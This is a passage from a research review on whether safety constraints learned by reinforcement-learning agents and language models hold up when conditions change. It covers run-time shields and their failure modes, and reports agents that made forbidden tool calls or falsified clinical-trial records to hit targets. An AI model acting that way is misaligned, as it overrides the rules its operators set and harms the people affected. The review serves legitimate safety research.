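If it considers 5,000 plans, the chance is over 99%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the more thorough planner is far more likely to break the constraint. The judge therefore has to become more accurate as the agent gets better at searching for plans.

### What the two sides assume about supervision

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate recognizing a constraint from giving it priority. Both sides can accept that a capable system will usually recognize what its designers want it to avoid. They still disagree about whether the system will keep treating that as a priority, which depends partly on how closely people supervise it.

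Optimists tend to assume that people stay involved. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still object to making one, so people can guide a system more capable than they are, and the system can ask them when it is unsure. Pessimists tend to imagine a system that works things out on its own over long periods and so finds options that nobody considered during training.

A thought experiment from this debate shows why such options matter. A designer creates humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and gives them a liking for views from high places, because looking out from them will help people spot food and danger. The designer tests them there, is satisfied, and leaves. When the designer returns today, people are indoors admiring the scenery in video games. The liking has survived, but people's own inventions have changed what it leads them to do. No test in the original environment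 could have revealed this, because video games did not exist.

Constraints can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot has learned to keep its own wheels out of an area where people work, because driving in was the only way it could cause harm there during training. If it later learns to push a loaded trolley across the area, the avoidance it learned may not apply. The cost signal would have counted the trolley hitting a person, but that never happened in training.

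Some optimists reply that training corrects bad behaviour just as reality corrects false beliefs, since designers penalize what they don't want. With a cost signal, this is true during training, at least while the limit is binding. Once the robot is deployed, a wet floor still makes it skid, but a violation no longer changes its behaviour unless someone keeps measuring cost and training the robot. Designers who do so can correct the robot's priorities as well as its skills, but only after it has committed violations in the real warehouse.

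Early results from language models give the pessimists some support. Anthropic reports that two models given identical fine-tuning expressed different values, depending on which principles their earlier training documents described. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made a difference in tests close to the training conditions but not in more realistic ones.

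### Constraints that protect reward and constraints that cost it

Constraints also differ in whether violating them reduces the task reward. If a hazard ends the episode, an agent that enters it loses all the reward it could still have earned. If a spill only adds to the violation count, it doesn't reduce the robot's deliveries, and avoiding it takes time.

Let g be the extra reward that an agent gains by going through a hazard instead of around it, q the probability that the hazard ends the episode, and V the reward still to come. The task alone favours going around if

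qV > g

A penalty λ on an event of cost c changes this condition to

qV + λc > g

For example, let V be 10 and g be 0.5. If the hazard ends one episode in five, qV is 2, and the agent has good reason to avoid the hazard even without a penalty. If the hazard never ends the episode, qV is zero, and the penalty is the agent's only reason to avoid it.

Suppose the agent has learned a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner of a maze instead of the cheese. It still has to stay alive to get there, so it has a reason to avoid a deadly hazard, just as a cheese-seeker does. The probability q depends on the hazard, not on what the agent wants. The penalty, however, affects the agent after training only if avoiding what it penalized has become part of what the agent pursues.

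This suggests the hypothesis that an agent pursuing the wrong goal after a shift will tend to keep avoiding hazards that would end its episode, but stop avoiding events that only incurred a penalty, when avoiding them interferes with that goal. The CoinRun agent fits the first half, since it dodged enemies on its way past the coin. The agent that followed its partner fits the second half, since visiting a wrong sphere lost it points but never prevented it from following. No published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of constraint directly, and there are several counterexamples.

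Ending the episode early can give an agent more reward than reaching its goal. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, an agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and −0.1 for every other step. An agent 20 steps from the goal could expect 1 − 19 · 0.1 = −0.9 for going there. If such a maze had a pit one step away that ended the episode, the agent would get −0.1 for jumping in, which is better than −0.9. The hypothesis should therefore refer to hazards that reduce the agent's total reward, whether or not they end the episode.

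The policy that avoided only remembered hazard locations is a harder case. Hitting a hazard that had moved kept it from getting the cheese, so avoiding these hazards would have helped with the task, but the policy didn't recognize them. When avoiding hazards helps with the task, that can preserve the priority an agent gives to avoiding them, but it doesn't help the agent recognize a hazard in a new form unless training included enough different forms.

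Keys and Chests raises a doubt about the reasoning itself. Collecting keys helped with the task in training, but the agent kept doing it in the test levels, where the extra keys only delayed its reward. It was evidently repeating what training had reinforced, without weighing whether the keys were still useful. Such an agent might also keep avoiding hazards that had become harmless, so its caution would tell us little about whether caution still helped with the task.

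By the same reasoning, caution learned only from a penalty might last as a habit. The Monster Gridworld agents, which lost a point per attack but never lost the episode, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. This behavior contradicts the second half of the hypothesis, at least for small agents that don't plan.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an agent that chooses its actions by what they will achieve will keep prioritizing avoiding a hazard it recognizes, as long as that hazard threatens its goal. If an agent acts from habit, its behaviour depends more on what training reinforced and in how many different situations.

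Even if the narrower claim is true, such constraints may not last as an agent becomes more capable, because it could learn to survive a hazard that used to stop it. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example above, qV falls from 2 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 the agent gains by going through. A robot that learns to push through a barrier without damaging itself no longer has a reason of its own to stop, although the people behind the barrier are in as much danger as before. Soares predicts this pattern, and it could affect a constraint that had looked secure because the task supported it.

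Designers might try to make avoiding a penalized event necessary for the task by ending every training episode in which the event occurs. This could work well for an agent that acts from habit. But a planning agent with an accurate model of the real warehouse would learn that driving through a spill there doesn't interrupt its work, so the task would no longer give it a reason to avoid spills.

### How a definition can decide the answer

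Experiments on goal misgeneralization seem to offer evidence that hazard avoidance generalizes like a capability, but some of that evidence comes from how researchers classify outcomes. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin appeared in random places during training and reported how often each agent failed in two ways. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

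Under this scheme, any death counts as a capability failure, whether the agent mistimed a jump or had stopped giving any priority to avoiding enemies. No result could therefore have shown caution failing the way a goal does. This mattered little for the experiment's own question, which was about the coin. Deliberate recklessness would also be hard to explain as the pursuit of a proxy in CoinRun, because an agent that dies reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. But we can't infer from the low rate of capability failures whether hazard avoidance generalizes like a capability or like a goal.

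Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the same death could instead be a failure of the agent's goal. They would count the agent as capable if it needed only slight tuning to start avoiding enemies again.

The difference would be easier to see if the agent could survive the hazard. Researchers could then record violations separately from success, in both the original and changed levels, and vary the length of the safe route. If the agent always reached its destination but hit the hazard mainly when the detour was long, this would be evidence that it no longer prioritized avoidance, and neither death nor failure to move would obscure that evidence.

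## How safety constraints hold up when conditions change

Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but several studies have measured how well trained safety constraints hold up when conditions change. In the most detailed one, policies learned to manage diabetes safely in one simulated patient but were clearly less safe with others. A filter that forecast the effect of each recommendation restored much of the lost safety. The failures seem to come more from a lack of skill and foresight than from pursuing a wrong goal.

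### One training patient, nine new ones

Kwon and colleagues built a simulator in which an agent advises a patient every five minutes. The agent can recommend insulin, which lowers blood glucose, or a meal, which raises it. The target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose outside that range can do harm, but low glucose is the more acute danger, so the cost function penalizes it more heavily.

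The benchmark covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms trained on a single patient, in episodes of one simulated day. The researchers then tested the policies, without further training, on nine other patients from the same group for seven days at a time. Patients differ in traits the agent can't observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

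Three of the algorithms (PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO) penalize cost, and the other five, including CPO, change the policy update. The table shows the percentage of time glucose stayed in range and a clinical risk index, where lower is better.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
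| CPO | 87.28 | 76.73 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36 | 77.70 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 | 75.42 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94 | 74.50 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29 | 75.20 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98 | 74.09 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79 | 74.43 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74 | 38.75 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of what a safe policy should achieve. Seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the training patient but missed both on the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, did slightly better on the unseen patients, but only because it had done so poorly on the training patient. It kept that patient in range for little more than a third of the time, which the researchers call a training failure rather than a generalization problem.

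The algorithms trained under a limit on a specially designed cost, not under these standards. The table therefore shows that patients became less safe, but not how far the policies exceeded their formal limit. The figures for the training patient appear to come from seven-day runs too. If so, the decline reflects the change of patient, not the longer episodes.

### A shield that forecasts each action

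The researchers then added a run-time shield to the finished policies. The shield uses a learned model of how glucose responds to food and insulin. The model combines several typical response patterns in the proportions that best fit a patient's recent readings, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

At each decision, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60, it strongly favours a rescue snack and penalizes every dose of insulin, without making a forecast.
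2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts and mostly leaves the decision to the policy. In this range small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and recommend snack after snack.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the insulin doses that the policy rates as most probable, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair over roughly the next two hours.
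4. It compares the lowest point of each forecast with a threshold of 80, which is the clinical limit of 70 plus a safety margin of 10. It compares the highest point with a threshold somewhat below 180.
5. It penalizes any action whose forecast crosses a threshold and lets the others pass. The policy then chooses using the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose glucose is at 130 and the forecast lows for three possible doses are 115, 90 and 74. The shield penalizes the third dose even though 74 is above the clinical limit, because if the forecast is only 5 too high, the true low would be 69.

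The agent can still take a penalized action. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%, subtracting 5 lowers the unsafe dose's probability only to about 40%. Subtracting 10 lowers it to less than half a percent.

### The guarantee and its assumption

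Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the actions that pass. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high at any moment in the forecast period. If the shield's threshold is the clinical limit plus ε, then for any action that passes,

P(glucose stays at or above the limit throughout the period) ≥ 1 − α

With a margin of 10, an action passes only if its forecast glucose never drops below 80. True glucose then never drops below 70 unless the forecast is more than 10 too high at some point. The same proof works for the upper limit, except that the forecast would have to be too low.

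Under the theorem, then, the policy's safety depends on the forecaster's accuracy. In the main accuracy test, the average error was 2.8 mg/dL and the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 4.4 mg/dL. The researchers chose a margin of about twice the root-mean-square error. But errors were much larger in a separate test that broke the results down by patient group. The average error was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups.

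For low glucose, what matters in the theorem is how much the forecasts overestimate at the worst moment, which is not quite the same as average error. But where the typical error is 30, a margin of 10 is unlikely to hold with high probability. The theorem doesn't cover penalized actions that the policy takes anyway, or decisions made while the forecasts are switched off.

### Gains and side effects

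The shield still helped in most cases. The next table shows how many percentage points it added to time in range, with the change in the coefficient of variation in brackets. This coefficient measures how much glucose varies around its average, so a negative change means steadier glucose.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 (−2.6) | +13.5 (−6.7) | +5.2 (−2.8) |
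| CUP | −0.2 (−0.7) | +4.2 (+0.5) | +3.7 (−3.9) |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 (−4.3) | +3.5 (−0.4) | +5.4 (−1.5) |
| CRPO | +7.8 (−1.2) | +8.0 (+0.0) | +11.8 (−7.3) |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 (−3.2) | +14.2 (−5.5) | +4.5 (+4.4) |
| RCPO | +6.9 (−3.9) | +12.7 (−0.8) | +0.9 (+5.0) |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 (−0.4) | +4.1 (−0.8) | +0.7 (+5.5) |
| PCPO | −0.1 (−3.6) | +2.0 (−0.1) | +2.9 (−0.5) |

The largest gain was about 14 points, for PPO-Lag in type 2 patients with a pump. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of about 6 points for type 1, but the figures in the table average to that only without CUP and PCPO. The average over all eight algorithms is about 4.5 points.

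Among type 2 patients without a pump, three algorithms improved time in range but made glucose noticeably less steady. The researchers think rescue snacks are the likely cause, because a snack quickly raises glucose away from the lower limit, and that rise counts as variation. The researchers consider the added variation acceptable when the risk index and the number of low readings both fall. For TRPO-Lag, though, time in range improved by less than one point.

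The shield reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In type 1 patients using PPO-Lag, the reported rate of hypoglycaemic events fell from 13.3% to 4.0%. The shield only reweights the actions a policy proposes, so it can't help much when few of them are good, as the PCPO results show.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse. It blocked insulin when glucose was low or falling and forced a correction when glucose was very high. In type 1 patients, the shield reduced CPO's hypoglycaemic events from 12.4% to 1.8%, but with PPO-Lag it raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and lowered time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%. The rules responded to the current reading and couldn't account for a correction's effect an hour later.

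### Adapting to hidden changes in physics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the idea on simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They trained two kinds of robot to reach targets, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varied between episodes, with values from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and either 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests. The tests also had more obstacles.

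Like the diabetes shield, this one infers the hidden conditions from recent experience. It first checks whether a hazard is close enough to matter, and if not, it lets the policy act freely. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and gives each a score:

score = predicted clearance from danger − safety margin

It then chooses at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the least bad one.

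The safety margin here comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. With 99 recorded errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the method takes the 98th smallest error as its bound. The shield uses an adaptive version, so the margin can grow when forecasts get worse. But the diabetes shield's margin stays at 10 even for the patients it predicts badly.

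Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of time steps that are unsafe:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the bound, and ε̄ allows for occasions when the shield can't select a safe action. If it always can, ε̄ is zero and a δ of 2% permits at most 20 unsafe steps in a thousand. If ε̄ is 5%, that limit rises to nearly 70. The researchers note that only complete knowledge of the dynamics could guarantee an ε̄ of zero. The theorem also assumes that the hidden conditions come from the range used in training, so the evidence for performance outside that range is experimental.

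In those experiments, the shield worked best when the training objective was also changed to steer the policy away from actions with high expected cost. Together they kept violations low and returns high in all four tasks. CPO also had few violations but earned less reward, and several other algorithms became erratic. Those algorithms had one advantage, because they received the true values of the hidden parameters while the shielded policies had to infer them. Knowing the parameters was evidently not enough to behave safely when their values had never occurred in training.

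### Why the diabetes results don't show a wrong goal

When conditions change, a policy may break a constraint because it doesn't detect the danger, can't avoid it, or no longer prioritizes avoiding it. In the diabetes benchmark, the agent's ability to detect danger changes little because a sensor reports glucose directly and the danger thresholds are the same for every patient. But patients respond differently to the same treatment, which affects the agent's ability to keep them safe.

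For example, a dose that lowers the training patient's glucose from 150 to 100 might lower a more sensitive patient's to 65. The simulator blocks insulin whenever the reading is below 70, so the low readings must come mainly from decisions the policy made earlier, when glucose was still acceptable. Training on one patient could hardly have taught the policy to anticipate differences in sensitivity.

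The benchmark is a weak test of whether the agent prioritizes its task or its safety limit, because the two seldom conflict. The reward is mostly for reducing predicted clinical risk, and the cost also measures clinical risk. In the warehouse example, by contrast, driving through a spill saved time. To test priority here, researchers would need to add a separate reward that the policy could increase by letting glucose drift out of range.

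An unsuitable dose for a new patient is more simply described as a mistake than as goal misgeneralization, which requires that the behaviour competently achieve something else after the shift. Nobody has identified what these policies would be achieving, though one could still say they learned a proxy such as "treat everyone like the first patient". The shield's success doesn't show which description is right, because the shield would penalize a dangerous dose whatever led the policy to recommend it.

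Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, had found the same kind of gap in games, where agents that performed perfectly in a few training environments could fail dangerously in new ones. In CoinRun, one of the games they tested, agents trained on 100,000 levels later kept dodging enemies. Variety in training may explain much of the difference between the two findings.

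### When the lava moves

An agent trained to cross a small grid called DistShift still avoided lava when conditions changed, but it no longer reached its goal. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained the agent with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about nearby squares, so Marton could read its rules directly.

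The agent solved the training grid consistently, but the tree showed that it had not learned the task. It followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it had learned not to step into lava but not how to get around it. When Marton moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck. Policies without a readable tree failed in the same way. After retraining with the lava and goal in random positions, the agent could solve the changed grids.

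Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, but under the definitions used so far, it is better described as a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing anything. "Follow the wall" is also closer to a habit than a goal, since it stopped working as soon as the layout changed.

The avoidance rule held up better than the route. The rule applied to lava wherever the agent saw it, whereas the route depended on where the walls, lava and goal were in training. This evidence comes from example layouts, not from measurements of how often the agent entered lava.

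These tests moved the lava without changing how it looked, so they can't show whether an agent avoids it for the wrong reason, by relying on a feature that marks the hazard in training but not elsewhere. *SEVI* (2026) comes closer. It tests how well a network predicts danger for a real robot after the surroundings change. In a task with a USB connector, the researchers added distracting objects or changed the cable while keeping the task and the definition of safety the same. To check that the change was large, they measured how far the network's internal features moved from their usual values. The distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar conditions and exceeded 8.5 in the new ones. This tests whether the network still recognizes danger in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't separate the features that might have marked the danger in training.

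In *HazardWorld*, the set of environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), what the agent must avoid changes at random between episodes. Each episode starts with a sentence stating the constraint, such as avoiding a blue square, so the agent can't succeed by always avoiding the same thing. The test sentences are new to the agent but describe constraints from its training, so the test measures understanding of new wording more than recognition of new hazards.

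A more direct test would follow the design of the yellow-gem experiment. Every hazard in training would be a red diamond. After training, the agent would face hazardous diamonds of other colours and harmless red objects of other shapes. An agent that had learned to avoid red would run into the diamonds and make needless detours around the red objects. No published experiment seems to have done this with a cost limit.

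### Does a sound shield make the learned goal irrelevant?

If a shield stops every unsafe action, whatever the policy selects, an agent with the wrong goal can't cause the harms that the shield covers. In the maze example, the corner-seeker with an exact shield never entered a hazard. As far as those harms are concerned, the agent might still waste time, but ordinary performance tests would reveal that.

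That conclusion requires a complete list of what counts as unsafe, and such a list is hard to transfer from one task to another. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes a method that learns constraints from expert demonstrations. Constraints learned while a simulated car drove to a goal were too lenient when the car had to push an object, and they led to more violations. The fixed-rule diabetes shield had a similar weakness. It protected well against low glucose but let high glucose become much more common.

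How much a gap in the list matters depends on the agent's goal. Suppose a policy keeps glucose in range by recommending many small meals, each with insulin to match. The patient eats and injects far more than necessary, but the shield doesn't intervene because the glucose forecasts look fine. The training reward in the diabetes benchmark discourages unnecessary meals and doses, but this can make up for the gap only if the policy has learned to pursue what the reward expresses. A policy that has instead learned the proxy goal of steady glucose would not avoid them.

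The shield's model also has to stay accurate after the shift. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate their forecasts. Blocking actions with a learned classifier has the same problem. Kenton and colleagues found that this and similar measures greatly reduced catastrophes in simple grids but did not reduce them significantly in CoinRun. Uncertainty estimates from a group of networks did help predict when a catastrophe was a few steps away, and a system could use them to decide when to ask for human help.

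A wrong goal can make an inaccurate model more dangerous. Suppose a shield approves every safe action and mistakenly approves 5% of unsafe ones. If a tenth of the policy's proposals are unsafe, about 0.6% of the approved actions are unsafe:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

If nine tenths of the proposals are unsafe, the figure is 31%:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31%

The shield is equally accurate in both cases, but a policy whose goal lies on the far side of a hazard will propose unsafe actions more often. The theorem for the diabetes shield avoids this problem by assuming that the forecast is reliable for each action, which good average accuracy doesn't establish.

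The average may not apply to such a policy. In both shielding studies, the forecasting model learned from data collected by an already trained policy. A policy with a different goal may reach situations that were rare in those data, where the forecasts are likely to be worse.

A shield that checks only a short way ahead can also miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the shield checks one second ahead, it will allow the car to continue at full speed 30 metres from a wall, because the car will still be 10 metres short of the wall a second later. By then a crash is unavoidable. An exact shield prevents this by excluding any state from which no safe course remains, but Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, because errors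 and computing time grow with each further step. A policy whose goal favours driving near walls is more likely to expose this weakness.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn that people may trust such guarantees too much when the assumptions behind them fail. They recommend treating a shield as one of several safety measures and reporting how often it intervenes. In their tests, it had to check actions between about 7% and 29% of the time, depending on the robot and the task. A sudden rise in that rate could reveal a policy that keeps heading for hazards on the shield's list, but it would not reveal one that competently does some other kind of harm, because the shield would have nothing to block.

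## Whether safety rules trained into language models carry over

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by shaping what the models write in conversation. Many of these models now also act as agents that search databases, move money or control robots. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, models acting as agents often carried out requests they would refuse in chat, although training on written refusals alone sometimes made their actions safer too. Sometimes the models missed the danger, and sometimes they recognized it and went ahead anyway.

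### A cost learned from people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method mentioned earlier, in which a language model learns from a reward model's scores. In RLHF, the prompt is the state and the model's answer is the action.

A single score mixes helpfulness with safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two, which connected language model training to constrained reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

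Ideally, no answer to any prompt would score above zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −m

The margin m controls how likely harmful answers are, and the averages cover the training prompts and the model's answers to them. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit, as in the methods described earlier. As with the vehicle in fog, the average can be acceptable even when a few answers are harmful. If nine answers score −2 and a tenth, harmful answer scores +7, the average is −1.1, which satisfies a margin of 1.

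Unlike a robot's collision count, the cost here is a neural network's estimate of what people would judge harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when people rank two harmless answers, a cost model trained on the rankings has to give one of them a higher cost. In one example, about a book with a jailbreak scene, the Safe RLHF cost model rated a harmless exchange unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while the paper's own model gave it 0.05. If a cost model instead rated harmful text safe, the text would get through while the constraint appeared to hold.

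Later methods strengthen the limit on average cost. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, replaces it with a high-confidence guarantee. That guarantee is only as good as the learned cost model, and it may not hold for prompts unlike those used to establish it. If a language model does harm after such training, it may have learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, or the feedback may have been faulty and the model learned from it as intended.

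### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

An early example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice.

Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the model's training included few harmful questions. If so, always giving an informative answer would have earned about as much reward as the intended goal of giving one only when the question was harmless.

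But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model would have learned what it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the feedback on such questions was noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore left the question open. A single answer also can't show whether the model failed to detect that the question was harmful or detected it and answered anyway.

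### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

More recent experiments give a model the same kind of request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 384 harmful requests each. In one version the model could only write an answer, and in another it had tools for tasks such as transferring money or retrieving patient records. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

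The third column of the table covers only requests the model had refused in chat and averages over three kinds of standing instructions. The last two columns compare neutral instructions with ones that included safety reminders.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to unsafe calls | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
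| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on about 150 of those. Command-R-7B looks safest mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

The safety reminders helped every model, Gemma most. Since a reminder teaches no new skill, the models must already have been able to recognize many of these requests as harmful. But the reminders may have made the models look for danger, take it more seriously, or both, and the improvement doesn't show which. The comparison with chat is also imperfect, because the versions with tools told the model which tools to use.

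A model can even refuse and comply in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) collected 17,420 runs from six leading models in settings such as finance and medicine. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorized, there were 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden tool call and refused in words. They scored the words from the last message, after all the tool calls, so a model might sometimes have refused only after seeing the data its forbidden call returned.

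They also tried a run-time filter that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Like the shields described earlier, the filter prevented harm without making the policy safer.

Cartagena and Teixeira sorted 4,972 unsafe runs by keyword search to find out why the models failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest unsafe runs, but in 222 of its 254 it identified the problem while reasoning and then proceeded anyway. In one run, it recognized that a rule applied but left enforcement to the tools' own access controls, reasoning that they would stop anything improper.

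DeepSeek V3.2 complied without any sign of concern in 39% of its unsafe runs. It may not have detected the problem, or it may just not have mentioned it. The researchers consider these percentages approximate because they don't know how often the keyword search was wrong.

### When training on words changes actions

Written refusals and actions are partly linked. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, asked seven open-weight models either to summarize a web page or to use the same page for something harmful. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summaries but for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, so the harmfulness of a request somewhat affected whether they used the tool. Still, when models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also refused in writing about a third of the time.

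The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. On new harmful requests, tool use fell by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in another and 61.5 in a third. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

The results for the other four models were unclear. One used the tool noticeably less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for harmless requests, and one began repeating fragments of tool calls. Any drop in harmful calls from these models might only have happened because they had become worse at using tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with one recipe, so their results show that refusals can carry over from words to actions but not how often they do.

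### A robot arm and a can of compressed air

Robots make it easier to see where a safety rule fails, because a model first has to recognize the objects in front of it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models control of a simulated pair of robot arms. One task, stabbing a baby doll, was openly violent. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in a pot of water.

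In chat, the models refused 73% of requests for instructions. When they controlled the robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on how they gave it commands. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers' position.

Failure to recognize the objects can't fully explain the drop. When a text prompt listed the objects and told the models that they controlled a robot, they refused the task with the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples and the one with the power bank in 68 of 70. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated robot, they never refused either task.

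In transcripts from the real robot, the most common failure was misidentifying an object. For example, two models described the doll as a bag. In other cases the model named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. Models went along with heating the can in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raised these dangers in chat. One model read the labels on two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, and still tried to mix them in 18 of 21 trials.

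In the compressed-air runs, the models seem more likely to have missed that the rule applied than to have decided to ignore it. They had knowledge of the danger but didn't use that knowledge while controlling a robot. Whether a model recognizes that a rule applies therefore depends on the task as well as on the model's knowledge.

The doll task comes closer to showing a change in priority. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it in every text sample, but when given the same list of objects and control of the simulated robot, it wrote that the doll was the target and attempted the stabbing in every trial. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stabbing a doll isn't violent in itself, so the model might reasonably have decided that no rule applied. They also used only one wording for each task and had a language model label the simulated runs.

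### When a rule stands in the way of a target

Researchers can test whether models give a rule too little weight by stating the rule and then giving the models a goal that is hard to reach without breaking it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, did this in 40 simulated workplaces. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial and invite only those who met the medical criteria. Only 30 patients qualified. Another 25 had a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0, and the agent could edit their records. One model decided without evidence that these results were typing errors and replaced them.

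Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. A panel of language models judged the runs, and no human checked the scores. The researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs. Each of the 11 models that had committed violations rated between 60.9% and 95.7% of its violating runs unethical.

These models could evidently recognize most of the violations, but they did so afterwards, in a separate task, when asked to look for misconduct. That doesn't show that they recognized the violations while they were working. Some may have focused on the target without considering whether the rule applied.

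Each scenario also came in two wordings, one that demanded the result and one that only described what depended on it. In the 473 pairs with valid runs of both wordings, models committed violations in 34% of runs with the demand and 29% of runs without it, so demanding the result made only a modest difference.

The setting could matter much more. In two scenarios with nearly the same data analysis, models manipulated the results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A fixed trade-off between honesty and success would not easily explain such a large gap, unless the models treated one case as having much higher stakes. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have interpreted their role, or the risk of being held accountable, differently.

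They recommend training an agent to treat rules as limits on which plans it may consider, rather than as penalties to weigh against reward. The delivery robot, for example, exceeded its limit because it kept applying a fixed penalty after training.

### Is safety harder to extend to new tasks?

A rule may also fail on a new task because safe behaviour there is harder to work out. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. The table shows how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's, with a different error scale for each kind of agent.

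| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
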